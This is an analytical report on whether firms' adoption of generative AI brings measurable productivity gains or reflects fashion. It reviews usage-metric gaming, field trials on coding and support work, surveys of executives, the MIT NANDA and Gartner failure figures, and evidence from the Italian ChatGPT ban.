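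Employees sometimes use AI just to raise their usage figures, which people in the industry call "tokenmaxxing". In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately using up tokens to reach usage targets. Fortune reported in May, citing the *Financial Times*, that Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a league table. By July, Meta and Amazon had scrapped the tracking, according to Fortune, and Amazon executive Dave Treadwell had reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token spending.

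This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Before the league tables, an engineer who used many tokens had probably found many uses for AI. Afterwards, an engineer might also use many tokens to win a title or avoid a poor review.

Some of the pressure comes from people who profit from AI use. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. In October, even firms in the top 1% on Ramp typically spent at an annual rate of about $122,000 per employee. Tinkoff and colleagues list "best practices" that are more common at companies reporting large gains from AI, including making AI use a factor in performance reviews. But those gains may have come from other things the companies did, so a company that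 copies only this practice may use more tokens without benefiting.

### What inflated use would look like

Different targets would produce different patterns in the logs. Suppose Velmar's board orders all 2,000 licence holders to use AI every week. If they comply only for show, a large number will send exactly one short message a week, many of them on Friday afternoon. The share of staff using AI weekly would approach 100%, but messages per user would stay very low. If people instead found the tool useful, we would expect weekly message counts to vary widely, with some people sending dozens.

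Ranking employees by how many tokens they use rewards volume, so the signs of inflated use would be very long runs with no human reply, the same request repeated with small changes, and output that nobody opens. Use would also rise shortly before performance reviews. Some of it would happen at night and at weekends, because an agent can raise an employee's score while the employee isn't working.

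Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use is stable through the working week and falls sharply outside it, just like their card spending. This is some evidence against large-scale, round-the-clock padding, but it does not rule out padding during office hours. It also does not show what happened at Meta or Amazon, whose habits may differ from those of Ramp's customers.

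Agents left running also cannot explain most of the growth in ChatGPT Enterprise, because the great majority of its output tokens came from ordinary chat rather than from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Employees could still have inflated their use with pointless questions. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by task with an automated classifier, but it would put a summary nobody needed in the same category as one a customer was waiting for.

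Usage logs alone are rarely enough to identify padded usage. An agent that works through the night may be wasting money or fixing a serious fault, and its token count could be the same in both cases. An employer can find out more than the supplier because it can check whether anyone used the results.

When a company closes a league table of engineers' token use, it can compare their token use and output before and after. If token use falls by half the following month and the engineers release as much working software as before, about half of the earlier tokens were probably used for show.

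## From faster tasks to company output

AI may help a company's engineers finish their tasks sooner without the company releasing more software. The time they save can be lost at several points before customers benefit. Researchers have measured some of these losses, mostly in software development, where nearly every step leaves a record.

### What a faster task is worth

Suppose a surveying practice employs 20 people who inspect houses for buyers. Each works 40 hours a week, which makes 800 hours in total, and a tenth of that time goes on writing reports. If AI lets them write a report in 20% less time, then

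time saved = 10% × 20% = 2% of working hours

That is 16 hours a week. If the surveyors spent all that time on more surveys, the practice's output would rise by about 2%. Even an AI that wrote the reports instantly would raise output by only 11%, because the surveyors would still do the other nine-tenths of their work.

The practice could easily end up with much less than 2%:

| What happens to the saved time | Hours left | Share of working hours |
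|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up report writing | 16 | 2.0% |
| Surveyors check the AI's drafts for mistakes | 12 | 1.5% |
| Some of the time becomes slack, such as a less hurried afternoon | 8 | 1.0% |
| Some extra reports wait for a senior surveyor's signature | 5 | 0.6% |
| Some of the extra work is appendices that no client wants | 3 | 0.4% |

These losses are invented, but none is unusual. The 16 hours come to 48 minutes a week for each surveyor, which is too little for another survey. The extra time may just make their week more pleasant, which is good for them but doesn't increase the practice's output.

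The practice also has to pay for the AI. If an hour of a surveyor's time is worth £30, the original saving is worth about £104 a month per surveyor, and the saving left at the end of the table is worth about £20. A £20 monthly licence would cancel out that remaining saving.

Competition can pass the rest of the practice's gain on to customers, as it may have done with quality programmes. If rivals buy the same tool and every practice cuts its fees, the practice's revenue per surveyor may not rise even though each surveyor does more work.

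A tenth of working hours may be too high for most firms now. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 US employees in December 2025, who said they used AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. That is 4.5% of a 40-hour week, and saving 20% of that time would free only 0.9% of working hours. This estimate is rough, because someone who spends five minutes writing a request to a chatbot may save an hour.

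### Experiments on single tasks

Some of the strongest evidence that AI helps people at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents. Their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

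The first draft of that study appeared in April 2023, so the 15% figure was measured with an early model. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top-performing agents work, so that problem may not be limited to early models.

A support team can resolve 15% more issues only if customers have 15% more issues. If 1,000 people a day need help, the faster team still helps 1,000 people, with about 13% fewer hours of work. The saved hours give agents more time between calls, which benefits the company only if it then employs fewer agents, moves some to other work, or keeps customers who would have left because of long waits.

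The largest randomised evidence on programmers comes from trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines the results for 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom received an AI tool that suggests code completions. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, according to MIT Sloan. These results are dated, because programmers have since moved from tools that complete a line of code to agents that write whole programs.

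Experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one.

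Listing the tasks before the coin toss made the result more trustworthy. A developer with AI might split one job into three or write longer code, which would raise a count of tasks or lines without more work getting done. But the trial covered an unusual situation, because the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew the code very well, so there was less for AI to help with.

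The developers also misjudged the effect. Before they started, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR considers them unreliable, and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because people who valued AI most avoided the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours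 with AI and 20 without it.

Developers who turn down paid work to avoid working without AI presumably find it useful, but the first trial showed that such beliefs can be wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026, and by 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as respondents think.

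AI can also make work worse without people noticing. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which management consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate on tasks beyond its abilities. Models can now do many more tasks than they could then, but people still need to recognise the ones that AI gets wrong, and the time they spend checking reduces the gain.

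### When everyone works faster at once

A trial that gives AI to some workers in a company cannot show what happens when all of them have it. Suppose a company has 100 developers who each submit five code changes a week, and reviewers who can check 500 a week. It gives AI to half the developers, who then submit eight changes each. The reviewers now receive 650 changes a week and still check 500, or 77% of them. If they check changes in the order they arrive, developers with AI complete 6.2 a week and the others 3.8.

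The trial would measure a gain of about 60% for the AI users, but the company still completes 500 changes a week because their colleagues complete fewer. We don't know whether reviewing was a constraint in the trials at Microsoft and Accenture, but their result also doesn't establish that total output rose.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of a whole company instead. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review before it becomes part of the product.

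He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target two months early. Very little of the increase came right after the announcement. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started to use AI and continued to grow as they used it more.

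Some of the doubling might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling reached all developers at about the same time, and could have come from AI or from something else. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. It is therefore fairly certain that AI raised output, but unclear by how much.

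The developers knew what the company was counting, but they apparently did not split their work into smaller pull requests to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than the number of pull requests. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. But the study does not measure what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

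In April 2026 the company spent about $856 per developer on tokens for its main AI coding tool. That comes to about $37 for each additional pull request if AI caused the whole increase, or about $60 if AI multiplied output by 1.5. Both amounts are small compared with an engineer's pay, so the tokens would be worth buying if the code was even moderately useful.

Reviewing was harder to expand. Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company dealt with this mainly by letting AI review more of them. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review. It now handles about 310, of which about 99 have no human review.

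This may have been sensible. The share of code changes that developers later undid did not rise, and if human reviewers were mostly approving good code, the company removed an unnecessary delay. But developers undo changes when they find an obvious fault. Code can also become gradually harder to understand and maintain, which may cost the company a lot in two years without showing up in this study.

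He and colleagues think the gain is probably larger at this company than at most, because it was keen on AI and set no limit on spending. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were old and large. A bank with 30-year-old software may therefore gain much less from the same tools than a young company.

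### More code than releases

A pull request is still some way from a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They then added up the effects of three generations of tools, from tools that complete code to agents that work on their own:

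| What the developer produces | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits increased by 180% and releases by only 30%. Anyone measuring AI's effect by lines of code would conclude that programmers had become 17 times as productive.

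The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check that the method does not show gains for every new tool.

Counting releases could understate the gain if developers now put more into each one. A company may still release one app a month but include six features instead of three. But the researchers also looked at four of the largest places to get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps has hardly any users.

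Many of these apps may be unwanted, or people may need time to find the good ones. The data are consistent with both explanations. The figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without appearing in any store.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. How much this work limits the gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At 1 or above, enough additional code could make up for any shortage of reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero and suggests that additional code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewing.

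A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights for code and human work, shows what 0.25 implies:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Code, human work and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output would rise only to 1.26.

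On these assumptions, an AI that writes code even faster would be worth almost nothing to the company, but one that took over some of the reviewing could be worth a great deal. The company that He and colleagues studied was moving toward having AI do some of the reviewing. A forecaster should therefore not assume that the gains now lost between writing code and releasing it will always be lost, or that better coding models will recover them.

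### What executives report

Few industries record their work in as much detail as software does, so researchers studying the rest of the economy mostly survey executives. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity so far, but the executives surveyed expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

That average depends on how Yotzov and colleagues turned answers into numbers. Executives chose between no impact, a small one (under 5%) and a large one (over 5%), and the researchers counted every small impact as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 60% of executives expected no impact, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. If the small gains actually averaged 1% and the large ones 6%, the expected gain would be about 0.9% instead of 1.4%.

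Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives predict their firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. That is a good sign, but AI's effect is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what sales would have been without it, whereas executives can later check a forecast against actual sales. The developers in METR's study misjudged AI's effect on tasks they had just done themselves, so we should not expect a finance director to estimate it accurately for a company of 500 people.

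*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 734 finance executives at American companies at the end of 2025. Most companies spend little on AI, and more than half of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. That is roughly $360 and $260 per employee, which would barely pay for redesigning anyone's work.

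Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and they also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, from which they calculated

implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

In an earlier version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues report that executives estimated the direct gain for 2025 at 1.8% on average, but that their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. So about two-thirds of the gain executives perceived had not raised revenue or reduced staff.

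Baslandze and colleagues think the missing gain is mainly delayed, because firms are still learning and experimenting, and better quality takes time to increase sales. They note that the reported gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026, which would fit a one-year lag in revenue. However, the 2026 figure was the executives' own forecast. Executives who believe AI has made their staff more productive will probably also expect revenue to rise soon, whether or not it does.

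The losses in the surveying practice would produce the same gap. Its director could see surveyors writing reports faster and report higher output per worker, even though the saved time went into checking, slack and unwanted appendices. Lower prices would also produce the gap, because the implied measure uses revenue. If competition forces a firm that produces 2% more to charge 2% less, its revenue hardly changes. Actual revenue for 2026 will help show whether the gains were late, but flat revenue could still mean that customers received them through lower prices.

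Executives who invested in AI mainly to improve products or reach customers reported larger implied gains, while those who invested to cut labour costs did not. This may be because a better product brings in revenue, whereas saving 48 minutes per employee rarely removes a job. But firms with growing markets may also be more likely to think about new products, so the motive may not have caused the gains.

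### Why the effect on a firm is hard to measure

Researchers cannot observe how a firm that uses AI would have done without it, so they compare that firm with others. But firms that adopt AI, like those that adopted computers, may have been doing better anyway.

Suppose that AI has no effect at all. Half of all firms are well run and grow their productivity by 3% a year, and the other half grow theirs by 1%. If 80% of the well-run firms adopt AI and 60% of the others do, then

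average growth among users = (0.8 × 3% + 0.6 × 1%) / 1.4 = 2.1%

average growth among non-users = (0.2 × 3% + 0.4 × 1%) / 0.6 = 1.7%

AI users appear to gain about half a percentage point a year from a technology that does nothing, which is about five times the gain that executives in the four-country survey credit to AI. This bias affects any simple comparison of users with non-users. A larger sample does not reduce it, because the mixture of firms stays the same.

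He and colleagues compared changes in output instead of levels because they had the same problem, as the developers who adopted AI early had already been much more productive. As with computers, comparing changes doesn't solve the problem if adopters were already improving faster. British firms whose productivity was growing faster were in fact more likely to use AI.

Random assignment can solve the problem. If a government gave AI training to 1,000 firms chosen at random from 2,000 applicants, well-run firms would be about equally common in both groups, and a later difference in output would probably be due to the training. Without random assignment, researchers need a substitute, such as the differences in AI expertise that McElheran and colleagues used, and good substitutes are hard to find.

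Another approach is to use official records instead of executives' estimates. Yotzov and colleagues cite Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who used Danish administrative data to estimate that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment by 2024, either for individual workers or for workplaces. This is useful evidence against large early effects on pay and jobs, but weaker evidence about output. If the surveyors did 2% more surveys for the same pay, the practice would gain, but the gain would not appear in data on earnings or employment. The data also end before companies began to use AI agents widely.

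Even a perfectly fair comparison could miss the effect, because firms' results vary a lot for other reasons, such as losing a big customer. A common rule of thumb for the number of firms a study needs is

firms in each group ≈ 16 × (normal variation between firms / size of the effect)²

If the standard deviation of firms' growth in sales per employee is about 15 percentage points, a study needs about 900 firms with AI and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% gain. For the same chance of detecting the 0.3% gain that executives report, it needs about 40,000 of each. A study of a few thousand firms that finds no significant effect can therefore rule out a large average gain, but not one as small as executives report.

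## Tests that separate useful adoption from fashion

A firm's decisions may reflect the gain from AI even when that gain is too small to detect in the firm's output. Managers and staff learn things about their AI tools that no survey records, and they act on this knowledge when they renew a contract, drop a project or complain about an outage.

A firm like Ormond can follow a fashion and still gain, so we need to distinguish tools that bring their adopters a net gain from tools that firms keep only because other firms have them. An observation helps to do this if it is much more likely in one case than in the other. A rising adoption rate helps little because we would expect it in both.

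| What to observe | If the tool brings a gain | If only fashion sustains it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals after a price rise or budget review | Firms cut idle licences and keep the rest | Firms cancel most licences | Contracts and bills |
| Abandoned projects | Firms drop weak projects and expand good ones | Firms drop projects and expand none | A list of every project a firm started |
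| Depth of use among firms that adopted at the same time | Use per employee grows | Use per employee stays flat or falls after the launch | Usage logs, including those of firms that left |
| Tasks | Use gathers in tasks where AI has measured gains | Use gathers where other people will notice it | Logs sorted by task, and experiments |
| Complements | Firms retrain staff and change processes | Firms buy licences and change little else | Budgets and staff records |
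| Timing | Purchases follow better or cheaper models | Purchases follow press coverage | Dated records of all three |
| Loss of access | Output falls or costs rise | Little changes | Outage times and daily output |

### Renewals and budget cuts

Renewal figures are much more informative when they count licences instead of customers. Suppose Velmar's supplier raises the price of a licence from £20 to £30 a month, which would increase the annual cost of 2,000 licences from £480,000 to £720,000. The finance director finds that 200 people use the tool every week and cancels the other 1,800 licences. Velmar still counts as a customer that renewed, but it has kept only 10% of its licences and its spending has fallen by 85%.

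A high renewal rate for licences doesn't always mean that companies find AI useful. Some contracts renew automatically or run for several years, and a board that bought AI to look modern may accept a higher price at renewal for the same reason. A firm may also cancel a useful tool because it has found a cheaper one that does the same job.

Companies' plans don't suggest a general retreat from AI. Gibson (2026), in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*, cites figures from the research company Gartner showing that 38% of companies were over budget on AI and 85% planned to spend more the following year. These are plans, though, and companies made them while AI was still in fashion.

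PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) surveyed 60 technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. At least 90% reported some return on AI, but only 5% to 10% reported a full return. At least half in every industry group expected full payback to take five to six years, and budgets were still rising. A company following a fashion would give these answers, but so would one early in a J-curve. An executive who expects payback in 2031 can also use that forecast to defend the spending at any budget review before then.

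Actual cuts are better evidence than plans. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* that Microsoft cut its internal spending on Anthropic's Claude by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year, and moved employees to its own GitHub Copilot. Blake writes for a small news site, so the figures need confirming. If they are right, Microsoft objected to the price of one AI product but still wanted its staff to use AI. Uber's cap on employees' token spending was a similar step. Both decisions are consistent with AI being useful but not worth unlimited spending. However, two technology companies with very large AI bills are a poor guide to what a food manufacturer will do with unused licences.

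Price cuts are a milder version of the same test. Firms on Ramp seem to have bought many more tokens in October 2026, when the average price fell. A firm that keeps AI for show has little reason to use more of it when it gets cheaper. But this is one month's data, and the average price also falls when firms switch to cheaper models.

### Abandoned projects

S&P Global found that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). By coincidence, Triplett quoted the same percentage for IT projects in 1998, when computers were already paying off for many large firms. An abandonment rate of 42% is therefore quite compatible with a useful technology. (Anyone who uses such a figure should also check whether it counts pilots or counts companies that dropped most of their pilots, because the two can differ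 a lot.)

A firm can do well while abandoning most of its pilots. Suppose it runs ten at £30,000 each and drops nine, and the tenth saves £200,000 a year. The firm recovers the whole £300,000 in 18 months, despite a failure rate of 90%. A failure rate of zero can mean that a firm, like Velmar, has never reviewed its AI tool.

A firm's behaviour after it abandons a project is more revealing. If it moves the money into the pilot that worked, it is choosing by results. If it starts ten new pilots each year and never expands any, it may be running them mainly to have something to announce. Researchers would need a list of every project the firm started, because companies rarely publicise the ones they drop.

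### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most famous figure on failed AI projects comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI. Fortune (2025) spread the claim as a finding about pilots. NANDA, a project spun off from the MIT Media Lab, develops technology for AI agents.

The report's own numbers do not support either version. In the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated custom or vendor-sold tools for specific tasks, 20% had piloted them and 5% had put them into production. So 80% never ran a pilot that could fail. As the podcast host Wiblin (2026) points out, 5% out of 20% means that a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded.

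The MIT NANDA study also counted a tool as a success only if users or executives reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school, who notes that a tool can miss this standard and still have a return above zero. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (Penn, 2025) quotes the report's admission that it observed projects for only six months. Electric motors and 1980s computers would probably have failed to meet the same standard within six months in most firms.

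The sample was small. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the 5% comes from the 52 organisations, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three of them. The 52 were not a random sample, but even if they had been, three successes would mean the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

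The more favourable figure of 25% is no more reliable. A fifth of 52 is about ten organisations, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Wiblin accepts that the study is too weak to add to what we know about AI in business. Raynovich's counter-evidence is a database of more than 130 companies that reported gains from AI. Raynovich admits to deliberately looking at successes, so the database can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

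Wiblin also objects that all four authors were developing or selling AI agent technology. The report concludes that existing tools fail because they do not learn or remember, and it recommends agent systems, including NANDA's own. The authors' stake in agent technology gave them a reason to describe existing tools as failures, though it does not make the conclusion wrong.

The report's evidence on unofficial use is more interesting for telling usefulness from fashion. Only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, yet she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she found its results better. Someone who uses AI without telling their employer isn't trying to impress the employer, so these employees evidently thought AI helped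 them, although they may have been as wrong about it as METR's developers were. A survey would have counted the lawyer's firm as an adopter because of the $50,000 tool, even though any gain came from ChatGPT.

Two months after the NANDA report, a Wharton report found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Romero (2025) compares the two reports in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*. Both findings could be true. A company that spends £50,000 on AI and gains £55,000 could belong to both Wharton's 75% and NANDA's 95%, because it has a positive return but no "marked" effect on its profits.

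### Gartner's 3%

In October 2026 the business press reported a similar figure. Gartner told a conference for human resources executives that 97% of organisations could not achieve "desired cost savings through productivity alone", according to Gibson. Press reports soon described the remaining 3% in other ways. The headline of *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* (Kelly, 2026) says that just 3% of companies have recorded cost savings with AI. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) describes them as companies that are exceeding their targets.

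These are different claims. Suppose three firms each wanted to save £1 million. One saves £600,000, another saves nothing but wins £2 million of new business, and the third saves exactly £1 million. The first two fall in the 97% under Gartner's wording. The first would be a success under Kelly's headline, but even the third would not be one under TechSpot's version, because it met its target without beating it.

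Gibson and TechSpot do not say how many organisations the 3% is based on, what Gartner asked them, or how large the desired savings were. They do give sample sizes for other Gartner figures. For example, 78% of 297 surveyed heads of human resources said their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value. TechInformed complains that the public release of another Gartner survey did not define how large a return had to be to count as positive.

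The 3% also depends on what companies hoped for. If boards double their targets next year and AI saves the same amount, the figure will fall. Three-quarters of board members expect AI to bring productivity and cost savings, so hopes are evidently high. Exaggerated hopes are typical of a fashion, but managers can also expect too much of a useful technology, or expect it too soon. The 3% therefore barely helps distinguish between fashion, a J-curve and a modest gain.

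The accountancy firm PwC asked a clearer question of a known sample, in a survey that TechSpot also cites. Of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, 56% said they had seen no cost or revenue benefit from AI. Like all executives' estimates, these answers may be wrong.

### How deeply firms use AI, and for what

Output tokens grew about fourfold in nine months among organisations that already had ChatGPT Enterprise. We would expect this if people kept finding new uses for the tool, whereas use of a novelty would more likely jump after launch and then decline. But managers can produce the same growth by rewarding use, as the league tables at Meta and Amazon did.

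The test also fails if it leaves out firms that quit. Suppose 100 firms start using a tool in the same month, and their employees each send ten messages a week. A year later, 60 of the firms have cancelled, and employees at the other 40 each send 20 messages a week. Use has doubled among current customers, but the average across all 100 firms has fallen from ten messages to eight. A supplier can truthfully publish only the first figure.

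It matters what people use AI for as well as how much. If a tool is useful, its use should gradually concentrate in tasks where experiments have found gains, such as answering customers' questions and writing code. If people mostly want to be seen using it, we would expect more use in presentations and announcements. MIT NANDA's researchers asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 between departments, and they gave about half to sales and marketing (the report also gives the figure as 70%). Yet some of the largest savings the researchers recorded came from back-office work, such as ending contracts for outsourced document processing.

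The report says this is because sales results are easier to measure and to show to a board, so executives may favour visible departments without following fashion. The $100 was also imaginary, so spending it on marketing cost them nothing.

Researchers run experiments where output is easy to count, so a task may be missing from the list of those with measured gains only because nobody has studied it. Ormond's staff would have failed this test when they started matching invoices with AI, while Castell's would have passed with their claim summaries, even though customers were paid no faster.

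### Spending on complements

In a survey of 1,973 managers, Gartner (2025) found that business units that redesigned how they work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that just introduced AI and encouraged people to use it. In a survey of 210 sales leaders, Gartner (2026) similarly found that sales teams that saved a fair amount of time with AI and put it into their most valuable work were 2.2 times as likely to exceed their customer growth goals. But 72% of sales organisations did not reinvest the time this way.

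Good managers may redesign work and also beat their goals for other reasons, so these surveys do not show that the redesign caused the success. A unit can also exceed its goals because it set low ones. What the surveys do suggest is that most firms have not made the changes on which a large gain would depend. Gibson cites another Gartner survey, of 1,865 employees, in which only 21% of the time that AI freed went into more innovative work. (The other 79% was not necessarily wasted, since people could have used it to do more of their ordinary work.)

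Spending on complements such as retraining is harder to fake than a sentence about AI in an annual report, because retraining 500 people is expensive and the sentence is free. Companies can still spend that money because of a fashion, as many did on business process re-engineering. Consultants now sell redesign for AI as well, so some firms will buy the complements for the same reason they bought the licences.

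Job cuts are a poor substitute for this evidence, even though they are also costly and visible. Gartner (2026) concludes that layoffs attributed to AI may free up money in the budget without delivering returns.

### Firms that had already adapted to remote work

Firms that adopt AI for practical reasons should adopt it sooner where it is cheaper to introduce. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, looked for this pattern among American firms that had moved to remote work during the pandemic. These firms had often invested in cloud systems, digital records and technical staff, which also make AI easier to use. If firms adopted AI only because it was fashionable, these investments should have made little difference to how soon they adopted it.

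Some managers like anything new, and would take up both remote work and AI for that reason. Schubert therefore used differences in how much pressure the labour market put on firms to offer remote work. For example, two similar firms might both have many jobs that people could do from home. One recruits in cities where most other employers can offer remote work, so it has to offer it too or lose applicants. The other recruits where few employers can. The first firm ends up with more remote work for reasons that have little to do with whether its managers like new things.

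Schubert measured AI adoption by the share of a firm's job adverts that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024. A 10-percentage-point higher remote-work share in 2021–22 raised that share by 0.4 points. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. The comparison within firms is more convincing because a firm's general enthusiasm for technology affects all its occupations and so cannot explain the differences between them.

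Companies that ordered staff back to the office showed a much stronger link between remote work and AI. Schubert thinks remote work suited these companies badly and they turned to AI to compensate. That would be a practical motive, but a company that orders staff back when many others are doing so may also be following a fashion.

The study supports the view that costs and preparation influence adoption, but it does not rule out fashion. Only about 0.1% of the average firm's adverts mentioned generative AI, so an effect of 0.4 points is surprisingly large. AI is probably also discussed more in cities with many employers that can offer remote work, and firms with many office jobs may be the most exposed to that discussion. Schubert controls for the city and the type of firm separately, but a fashion that was strongest among office-based firms in those cities would still look like an effect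 of remote work.

Firms can also use job adverts to appear modern. The adverts show what a firm asks of applicants, not whether anyone there uses AI or produces more with it. So even if Schubert is right about why firms adopted AI, the results don't show how much those firms gained.

### Better models or more publicity

A new model usually brings better performance and heavy press coverage in the same week, so a jump in purchases after a release could be a response to either.

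Researchers can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of publicity by studying releases that improve only one kind of work. Suppose a new model is much better at writing code and no better at anything else. Publicity reaches every industry, but the improvement matters mainly to firms that write software. If the share of firms buying the model rises by six percentage points among software firms and by one point among food manufacturers, about five points of the software firms' increase probably reflect the better model. If the shares rise by six and five points, most of the increase looks like a response to publicity.

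This comparison assumes that publicity affects both groups equally, but it may not, because software firms read more about AI. They may also learn about a real improvement from the press. A purchase that follows an article is a sign of fashion only if the buyer would have bought even if the article had nothing new to report. The best evidence would therefore come from the reverse case, when coverage surges but models and prices stay the same.

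### When firms lose access

Taking a tool away is the most direct way to find out whether anyone needs it. This happened across Italy in April 2023, when the country's data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub records to compare the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. In a first study of about 8,000 users, Italians' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks.

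A later study by the same economists, with more than 36,000 users, found mixed evidence that ChatGPT was useful. During the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both studies looked at individual programmers and an early model, and many of the programmers could get round the block, so the results do not show what a company would lose from a ban today.

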